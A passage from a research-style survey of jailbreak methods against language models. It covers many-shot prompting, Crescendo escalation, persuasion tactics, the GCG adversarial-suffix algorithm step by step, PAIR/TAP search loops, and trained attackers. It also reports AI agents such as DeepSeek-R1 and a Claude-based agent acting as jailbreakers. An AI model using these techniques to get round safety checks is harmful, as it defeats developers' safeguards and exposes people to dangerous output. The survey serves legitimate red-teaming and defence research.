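The left side measures how improbable the harmful answer is on average, so the attacker wants it to be small. $C$ sets the starting difficulty, $\alpha$ how quickly examples reduce it, and $K$ a floor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. The probability of the harmful answer is then $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, with one example, about 8% with 16, and about 54% with 256. With five examples it is only about 1%, so a test that stopped there would rarely elicit the harmful answer.

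Ordinary safety training did not solve the problem. Anil and colleagues found that it made the attack harder to start but left $\alpha$ roughly unchanged. In the made-up case, doubling $C$ to 20 means the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same probability, which is a real obstacle only while the model's maximum prompt length is short. Training the model specifically to resist these prompts also failed to stop sufficiently long ones.

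Performance on harmless tasks also improves with more examples according to a power law. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer could not easily remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. Larger models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer of them. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in a later open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The basic attack requires an interface that lets the attacker insert an invented dialogue, which ordinary chat websites did not offer in 2024.

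### Conversations that escalate

An attacker can also use a real conversation to work towards an answer the model would refuse if asked directly. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, which starts with an innocent question and then asks for a little more each time, referring back to what the model has just written. A user of the cinema chatbot might ask about the director's earlier films, then the themes of the new one, then how the last scene develops those themes. If the model refuses, the attacker deletes that turn and tries a different one.

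An automated version of the attack held ten conversations for each of 50 harmful tasks. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of the conversations succeeded, and for 98% of the tasks at least one of the ten succeeded. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested what the earlier turns contribute, using a mild example on Llama-2 70B. The user asked for a history of swearing, then for a history of one swear word, then for a paragraph that used it. The researchers estimated success from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". Success was 99.9% with all three turns and 17.3% without the first. When the last request named the word instead of referring back to it, success fell below 1% even with both earlier turns. This is one example on one old model, but it suggests that much of the attack's success comes from the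 model's own previous text, and that an attacker gains by never stating the request outright.

In a larger comparison, *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) generated 1,500 five-turn conversations and sent the last request of each to seven models with and without the earlier turns. On illegal activities, the earlier turns raised GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers from 0.7% to 33.5% and GPT-5's from 28.9% to 43.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed near zero. On offensive content, they lowered GPT-5 Mini's rate from 78.8% to 68.2%. The last request already contained an excuse for asking, which probably explains why some models answered it so often on its own.

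An academic or technical framing alone may be enough to get some newer models to answer. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 succeeded, three of them through such a framing in the first round, before any escalation. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models. But a researcher who reports only that a ten-turn attack succeeded may be crediting the later turns with what the first message did.

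Escalation has also worked against an open model with "circuit breakers", a safeguard added to the model itself. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automated scorer rated 54.2% of Crescendo attacks on this model as successful. Because its judgments sometimes differed from their own, the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

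### Persuasion

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether tactics that salespeople and fundraisers use, such as flattery, deadlines and appeals to authority, also work on models. They applied seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini to requests that GPT-4o mini insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. Over 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33% to 72% when the requests used these principles.

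The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each persuasion principle, the researchers paired a persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance, including partial answers, rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

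| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something smaller first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly in 19. The study's main strength is its matched controls, which make it hard to attribute the rise to longer prompts or to a story around the request. The number of repetitions also makes chance an unlikely explanation.

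The control prompts are carefully matched to the persuasive ones, except for commitment. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control is a single question, while the persuasive version first has the model answer an easier, related one. The prompt therefore contains an example of the model complying, which makes it many-shot jailbreaking with one example. The other six principles raise compliance by about 12 percentage points on average.

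Compliance without persuasion (the control column) ranged from 19% to 57%, although every row used the same models and substances. Supposedly neutral framing therefore made a difference of up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. If the bare question was the control for commitment throughout, it got 47% compliance, more than the persuasive versions of authority, unity, liking and reciprocity. So the experiment shows that a social cue matters when the framing stays fixed, but not that persuasion beats a direct request.

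The percentages also don't apply to requests that models nearly always refuse. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so that compliance could rise or fall. Franco tested persuasion on the 7,826 harmful requests, with one rewrite of each and a stricter standard for success. Persuasion worked on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. A newer model also wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so part of the increase from Fable 5 may come from a better attacker.

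### Are models persuaded as people are?

Two details support comparing models with people. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that models comply more when a prompt cites a survey in which people favoured the request, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. They also said that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic, as people often do when they notice that someone is manipulating them.

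According to the researchers, these rephrasings work because human writing contains many cases of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and a model trained on it learns which responses usually follow such cues. Later training then rewards polite, cooperative answers. The researchers do not claim that models feel flattered or rushed.

A rival, non-psychological explanation is that refusal training covers a limited set of requests, presumably mostly plain ones, and an unusual framing may fall outside it. This failure, called mismatched generalisation, would help explain why attacks that apply no social pressure can work, such as a change of tense or a poem about an oven. The best evidence comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. On 50 requests not in the training set,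 the success rate of the past-tense attack fell from 74% to 0%, though the model also refused 22% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 3%.

But unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation either. Requests about the future should be about as unfamiliar as requests about the past, yet they worked less well in 2024, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Said and Sani found that later models gave fewer unsafe answers to requests in the future tense than in the present tense (42.8% against 60.0%). The Wharton persuasive prompts and their controls were also about equally unfamiliar, yet they got different results.

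The two explanations work better together than either does alone. Where refusal training is limited, the patterns of ordinary text have more influence on the answer, and some of those patterns are social. On that view, "persuaded" describes the behaviour fairly but is misleading about its cause. Training a model to refuse well-known tricks would also produce the backlash against obvious tactics.

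Researchers could help separate the two by training a model to refuse requests that appeal to authority, then testing it with flattery and false deadlines. If the model resisted those too, that would suggest it handles them all as one kind of social pressure. If each tactic needed its own training examples, as past-tense rephrasing seems to, the comparison with people would be much less useful.

### How widely a technique works

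A jailbreak that works once may have depended on a lucky wording or a single topic. Crescendo is a general method that succeeded at least once on 98% of tasks against GPT-4, but the attacker had to build a new conversation each time. An unskilled person could not reuse a successful conversation for a different task, as they could with a DAN prompt.

Many-shot prompts can also work on topics their examples don't cover, if the examples are varied enough. When Anil and colleagues requested deceptive content using only examples from the discrimination category, the attack failed. With examples from every category except deception, it worked as well as with examples of deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the answer to a forbidden question or have examples from the same field. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a universal jailbreak.

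Persuasion carries over less well across topics and models. In Franco's test, it succeeded on 15.7% of criminal and economic requests to Fable 5.1 but on 1.0% of requests about private data. Against Fable 5, the model's immediate predecessor, it succeeded on at most 0.8% of requests in any of the ten categories.

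## How does gradient search find an attack prompt?

An attacker who can see a model's parameters can use a program to search for tokens that change the model's answer when added to a request. The result is usually an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens placed at the end of the request. Role-play, verse and flattery use words that a person might plausibly write, but most suffixes look like nonsense because the search selects tokens only for their effect on the model's probabilities.

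### Why text is harder to search than an image

A gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the output changes as that number rises. With an image, the attacker can use these rates to adjust the pixels directly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks in which a typical step moves a pixel by less than 1% of its range.

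An attacker can't take such a step in text, because they can only replace one token with another. The slopes still exist for the numbers in each token's vector, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found it fairly easy to attack a model by adjusting those vectors freely, as they report in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. But the adjusted vectors usually don't match any real tokens, and a public chatbot accepts only text. An earlier method, PEZ, repeatedly rounded the vectors to real tokens during the search. Zou and colleagues tried using it to make two open models output exact strings, but it never succeeded.

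The attacker also cannot try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and even for one existing suffix there are 640,000 ways to swap a single token.

### The objective

The attacker also needs a goal that a program can score. One particular full answer would be too narrow, since many other answers would do just as well. Zou and colleagues therefore aimed only at the opening of the answer, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the cinema chatbot that must not give away endings, the opening might be "Sure, here is how the film ends". If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^{*}$ the chosen opening, the search minimises

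$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log P(y^{*} \mid x, s).$$

This number, the loss, is 0 when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less likely. A loss of 3 means a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

The method relies on the model continuing to comply once it has started, much as an explanation usually follows such an opening in ordinary text. The opening repeats the request because, if the target were only "Sure", the search might settle on a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke. That suffix would give a very low loss, but the response would reveal nothing about the film.

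### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of swaps and then tests the shortlist on the model itself. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Start with a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens.
2. Run the network forward and back once, and use the gradient to estimate how each possible single-token swap would change the loss.
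3. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Pick 512 of these at random, run the model on each resulting suffix and compute the true loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest true loss and go back to step 2.

After 500 rounds, the program has tested 256,000 suffixes. The search is "greedy" because it always takes the best of the swaps it has just tested, and the "coordinates" are the token positions.

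The estimate in step 2 is a short calculation. If the current token has the vector $e_{\text{old}}$, a candidate has the vector $e_{\text{new}}$, and $g$ is the gradient at the current token, then

$$\text{estimated change in loss} = g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the current token's vector is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1.0)$. The candidate $(0, 1)$ differs from the current token by $(-1, 1)$, so the estimated change in the loss is $0.5 \times (-1) + (-1.0) \times 1 = -1.5$. The table adds two more candidates and the true changes under an invented loss, $\mathcal{L}(a, b) = 3 + 0.5(a-1) - b + 2(a-1)^2$, which has this gradient at $(1, 0)$.

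| Candidate | Difference from current token | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | +2.5 |

A program that picked swaps by the estimates alone would choose $(0, 1)$, which would raise the loss from 3 to 3.5 and lower the probability of the opening from 5% to 3%. Testing the candidates shows that $(1, 1)$ is the better swap, since it lowers the loss to 2 and raises the probability to 14%. The estimate is wrong because the gradient gives the slope only at the current token, and a swap moves far enough for the slope to change.

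### From AutoPrompt to a universal suffix

HotFlip, the character-swapping method of 2017, used only the estimates. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the check against the true loss, though its aim was to find out what models know rather than to attack them. Its program had the model RoBERTa judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews by adding the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each one. RoBERTa scored 91.4% with these words and 85.2% with a sensible prompt written by hand.

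AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. This small change made a large difference when Zou and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a well-defended open model from Meta. They used each method to find a single suffix and tried it on 100 new harmful requests. AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 35% of them and GCG's on 84%.

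To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for 25 of them. It begins with one request and brings in the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Adding the losses from several models in the same way makes the suffix more likely to transfer to other models.

### The 2023 results

In direct attacks, the shared suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and 84% of those to Llama 2. When the program searched for a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna but only 56% of those to Llama 2.

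More surprisingly, the suffixes also transferred to closed models. Zou and colleagues tested this with suffixes built on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives success rates over 388 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four prompts worked.

| Target | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
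| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The middle column is the fairer guide to what one suffix could do, although it still uses the best suffix for each target. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to give a harmful answer to each prompt. Zou and colleagues attributed the success on GPT-3.5 partly to transfer between related models, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

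The published GCG suffixes soon lost most of their effect on GPT models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes *JailbreakBench*-style tests in which GCG's success rate had dropped to about 5% by June 2024, probably because of safety patches made after the strings were released. The tests used the old strings, and a new search might have found more effective ones.

### Was transfer overstated?

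Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They used a classifier to judge the answers and measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful ones. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had safety training based on preferences between answers. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not transfer reliably even to the 13-billion-parameter version. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

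They claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible. Their results also varied a lot between runs. Of three suffixes optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 together, two got no harmful answers from either model. A study that reports only its best suffix can therefore make GCG look much more reliable than it is.

Transfer also seems to work better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models. Those from Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on the easier Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Within a single model, some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others, and similarity of meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether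 a suffix would carry over. (The explanation seems to lie in how a suffix shifts the model's internal signal for refusing.)

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found the same imbalance among five open models. Suffixes from the other four models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, at most 5% of requests to Qwen 2.5 and none of those to Llama 2. They counted a success if the string worked either after the request or before it. On Vicuna, more than half of the successes came only when the string was placed before the request, a position it had not been optimised for. Vicuna may be vulnerable to many strings of this kind, which would make it a poor test of transfer.

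The most relevant figures for recent closed models come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which tried to make models that use tools such as email take an unauthorised action. Strings that had worked on the small open model Qwen3-4B were tested on other models. Larger Qwen3 models carried out the action in 22% to 36% of attempts, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in under 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in up to 7.7%. Triggering a correct tool call is harder than getting a chatbot to start an answer, so the rates for jailbreaks could be higher. But the sharp drop outside the Qwen family fits the earlier results. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports a similar drop, from 58.6% to 5.55%, when a GCG-based injection was moved to Llama 3.1.

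Attack suffixes do transfer, as the 2023 paper found, but mainly between related models and to weakly defended ones, so a suffix from one open model won't necessarily work on most others.

### Direct attacks on newer open models

An attacker who can download a model doesn't need a prompt that transfers from another model, but GCG still does poorly on some newer open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, and attributes the low Llama rate to Meta's strong safety training.

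That explanation overstates the model's robustness, because Llama 3 resists GCG much better than it resists some other attacks. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) lists a similar GCG success rate for Llama-3-8B, 9.0%, but 92.7% for its own search method, RAILS, and 95.0% for an older method that searches for a suffix inside a long handwritten template. RAILS could try up to 20 prompts per request, which helps it but probably doesn't explain the whole gap of more than 80 points.

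Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, argue that larger models are harder to attack. GPT-4o judged 62.6% of answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to be harmful, compared with 39.9% from one with 1 billion and 4.0% from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. There were only three models, each from a different developer, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of training. The search was also short, at 200 rounds of 100 candidates each, and a large model may need a longer one. On GPT-OSS-20B, requests for harmful code succeeded 12.3% of the time, about three times the 4.0% rate above.

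### A compliant opening is not a harmful answer

GCG's objective rewards the first few words of the answer, and a model can produce those words and then refuse. The cinema chatbot might write "Sure, here is how the film ends", followed by an apology and no ending. The loss would be nearly zero even though the attack had failed.

Nurlanov and colleagues tested two versions of RAILS on Llama 2. The basic version submits the suffix with the lowest loss, and it succeeded on 42% of requests. The full version keeps 100 suffixes from different stages of the search, runs each one on the model, and uses a classifier to find those that produce harmful answers. It succeeded on 80% of requests, or 78% when it could submit only one suffix at the end. The lowest loss is evidently a poor guide to which suffix produces the most harmful answer. But some of the gain comes from checking 100 suffixes on the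 target, which gives the attacker 100 attempts.

The same gap can inflate published success rates. Many GCG studies count an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". By that rule, attacks on Tan and colleagues' smallest model succeeded on 93.3% of requests, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

One remedy is to change the objective. Peng and colleagues describe IRIS, which also penalises refusal tokens during the search. The resulting suffixes work on more requests and transfer better.

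### Does the search need the gradient?

GCG's most obvious limitation is that computing a gradient requires white-box access. But the gradient may contribute less than GCG's name suggests. The basic version of RAILS uses no gradient and instead makes random swaps and keeps the best. With the same number of tests and the same suffix length, it succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 45% for GCG, a difference within the margin of error. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlist with random tokens in their tool-use attacks, the success rate rose from about 25% to about 33%.

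The toy example suggests why. The slope at the current token is a poor guide to the effect of switching to a distant one, so much of the search's progress comes from testing the candidates. The attacker mainly needs a score for each of several hundred thousand suffixes. RAILS takes its scores from next-token probabilities, which anyone running an open model can read but many chatbot services do not reveal.

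Searching without gradients also makes it easier to find suffixes that work across models. Gradients from two models are hard to combine when the models divide text into different tokens, but a program can send the same text to both and add up the losses. RAILS suffixes built on a mixed group of open models succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo. Those targets are now old, and the attacker again had up to 20 prompts per request. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, which worked best on the model used to find them.

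The search is slow. Hofer and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on a high-end processor for one GCG run against a model with 4 billion parameters, and about 22 hours to search for one string that worked across 18 tasks. The string may also fail when the attacker uses it, because the program optimises a sequence of tokens but the attacker sends text, which the model may split into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues had to discard every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

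### Readable suffixes and trained generators

People easily notice a string of random-looking tokens, and a filter can block text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Two methods, both called AutoDAN, try to avoid detection by using readable text. *AutoDAN* (2023) uses gradients to write a readable prompt from scratch, and reports that these prompts easily passed such filters and transferred better to closed models than unreadable ones. The other AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines prompts that people wrote and keeps the most successful. In Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison, this genetic version succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Vicuna but only 2.4% to the better-defended Llama 2 and Llama 3.

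*AdvPrompter* (2024) makes each attack faster by training a separate language model to write suffixes. The trained model produces a readable suffix for a new request in one or two seconds, while earlier methods took 20 minutes to several hours. *GASP* (2024) criticises AdvPrompter for adapting poorly to a particular target and finding its training examples inefficiently, and instead trains the generator on feedback from the target. More recently, researchers have tried diffusion models, which build an output by gradually removing noise. As of mid-2026, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found only four papers that used them to attack text models.

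### AI agents that improve the search

Researchers have published more than 30 variants of GCG and related methods, and AI agents can now develop better ones. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 existing methods. It wrote a new search algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of compute and studied the result, then repeated this cycle about 100 times.

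One experiment tested attacks meant to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard classifier, label harmful requests as safe. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best algorithms from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%. The researchers chose each run's best algorithm by its score on those same 40 requests, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

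Another experiment avoids most of that problem. The agent developed its algorithms by trying to make three older open models output random tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, with the goal of making it output one fixed word. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting known techniques.

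In both experiments the attacker wanted a short, fixed output, so a low loss was almost the same as success. When the goal is a long harmful answer, optimising the opening better doesn't guarantee that the model will write the rest. Still, the results mean that a model's resistance to standard GCG is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep improving the search.

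## How do automated rewriting and repeated attempts find attack prompts?

An attacker who sees only a chatbot's text can't use gradient search but can search by trial and error. An attacker model writes a version of the request, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. This loop repeats until the score is high enough or the attacker reaches a limit on queries, the prompts sent to the target. Against the cinema chatbot, the first prompt might request the ending for a film student. If the chatbot refuses and the judge gives a low score, the next prompt might request it for a proofreader checking the script.

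### PAIR and TAP

The best-known version of this loop is PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). After each failure, the attacker model receives its earlier prompts, the target's answers and the scores, then writes a short note on what to improve, followed by the next prompt. The target receives only the newest prompt, so PAIR does not build up a conversation with it as Crescendo does. PAIR ran up to 30 separate streams per request, with three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

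On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks averaged 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR's averages exclude the requests on which it failed, which an attacker can't identify in advance. On GPT-4, 48 successes averaging 23.7 queries and 52 failures at 90 queries each add up to about 5,800 queries, or 121 per success. On Claude 1, where PAIR succeeded on three requests with a published average of 13.7 queries, the same calculation gives about 2,900 per success.

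PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a stream. Streams of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from starting many streams than from refining prompts within each one.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt it is working on. An evaluator model discards the variations that no longer match the original request, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. If none succeeds, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and branches again from those, for up to ten rounds. The table compares the two methods on 50 requests. Its query averages include requests for which the attack failed.

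| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

Branching contributes most of the gain in success. With one variation per round instead of four, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran that version 40 times per request to make up for its fewer queries. Pruning mainly saves queries. Without the off-topic check, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4, and success fell to 72%, probably because off-topic prompts sometimes took all ten places. GPT-4 both guided the search and judged success, which could have inflated the results, but human judges found a similar pattern.

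The judge inside the loop matters less than the attacker model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with several judges and found that the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge helped only to pick the best single prompt afterwards. They also gave PAIR, TAP and Crescendo the same number of queries, and TAP did best overall.

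### Prompt optimisers as attackers

Developers use similar loops for ordinary work. A prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites an instruction to raise a model's score on a task, and it works just as well if the score measures harm. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, a student workshop paper at the language-processing conference EACL, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) tested three optimisers from DSPy, a toolkit for building programs around language models. GPT-5.1 scored each answer's danger from 0 to 1, and the optimisers searched for the system prompt with the highest average score across 150 harmful requests.

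The mean danger score of Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.79. With the most effective optimiser, SIMBA, Llama 4 Maverick went from 0.22 to 0.62, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.05 to 0.35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.65 to 0.77. These are average scores, so 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the attacks worked. The optimisers searched for prompts that GPT-5.1 would score highly, and GPT-5.1 also gave the final scores, so an optimiser could have found wordings that it overrates. The researchers checked only 25 of its scores by hand.

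The attacker must also control the system prompt. Someone building an application on a model can do that, but someone typing into a finished chatbot can't, so these results apply more to attacks by developers.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each request. An attacker model can instead learn from its successes through reinforcement learning, in which the judge's score is the reward and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The model may settle on a single trick, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did with the word "invisible". Li's *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* counters this by pushing each round of training towards prompts that earlier rounds missed, and reports success on every request in the widely used AdvBench list.

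A well-defended target creates a different problem. Training compares the scores within a group of prompts, and if the target refuses all 64 prompts in a group, every score is zero and nothing shows which prompt came closest. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, therefore began with an easier target. They trained a copy of the target to stop refusing, recorded the change $\Delta W$ in its parameters, and built intermediate versions

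$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W,$$

where $W_0$ is the original model. Training starts at $\alpha = 1$, where refusals are rare. Each time the average score reaches a threshold, $\alpha$ drops a little, until at $\alpha = 0$ the attacker faces the original target.

They tested the new method on requests for which thousands of prompts from an untrained attacker had all failed. Against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, attackers that were each trained on one request succeeded with 26% to 61% of their prompts. Training directly on the original model worked for only one of the four requests, with a 16% success rate. Against Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the new method's success rates ranged from under 1% to 50%, and some training runs found no successful prompts.

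Training against a series of easier versions of the target helped less, or not at all, when one attacker trained on eight requests together. On 39 requests it had never trained on, the attacker succeeded 54% of the time against gpt-oss-120b with the series and 56% without it. The easier requests among the eight may have helped in the same way as the easier versions. Against Gemma, the series still raised the success rate from 7% to 44%, but an older method that estimates how close each prompt came to success did better on both targets, at 60% and 63%. Building the easier versions also requires the target's parameters, so the attack is black-box only after training.

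Training an attacker can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained against an AI agent succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on very hard tasks it had not seen before, up from 1.7% without training. On the tasks it solved, the average number of attempts before a success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Training doesn't always help this much. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports that its trained attacker beat PAIR in four of six settings, but against GPT-5.4-mini, under one of two judges, training lowered the target's score only from 84.4% to 84.0%.

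### Reasoning models and the capability gap

A sufficiently capable model may not need this special training. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models a system prompt with a harmful goal and some persuasive strategies, then left each to hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The attackers planned in reasoning that the targets didn't receive. On 90% of the 70 requests, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give an answer with the highest harm rating. Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, largely because it kept announcing its tactics or began defending the target.

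The study's headline rate of 97.14% counts a request as a success if *any* of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-graded answer. With four attackers trying each target, the rate was 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-graded answer more than 4.28% of the time. This control doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having four ten-turn conversations instead of asking one question.

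Panfilov and colleagues studied how an attacker's ability compares with its target's. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models so that all would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. For an attacker that scores $a$ and a target that scores $t$, the capability gap is

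$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the success rate $s$ on a typical target follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

When the attacker and target have equal scores, $\delta = 0$ and the predicted success rate is 31%. The rate rises to about 73% if the attacker scores 82% and the target 62%, and drops to about 7% if those scores are reversed. The researchers infer that human testers will find it harder to break future models, and that each stronger open model makes existing systems easier to attack.

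The curve is better evidence for the second point than for the first. The forecast for people rests on an assumed human score of 89.8%. Newer models have also usually had both better safety training and higher test scores, so the two effects are hard to separate. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, presumably because of how Meta had trained them to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues warned that specially trained attackers might not fit the curve. Burzyński and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter attacker beat a 120-billion-parameter model more than half the time.

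### Plain repetition

An attacker can do without any cleverness and simply ask many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

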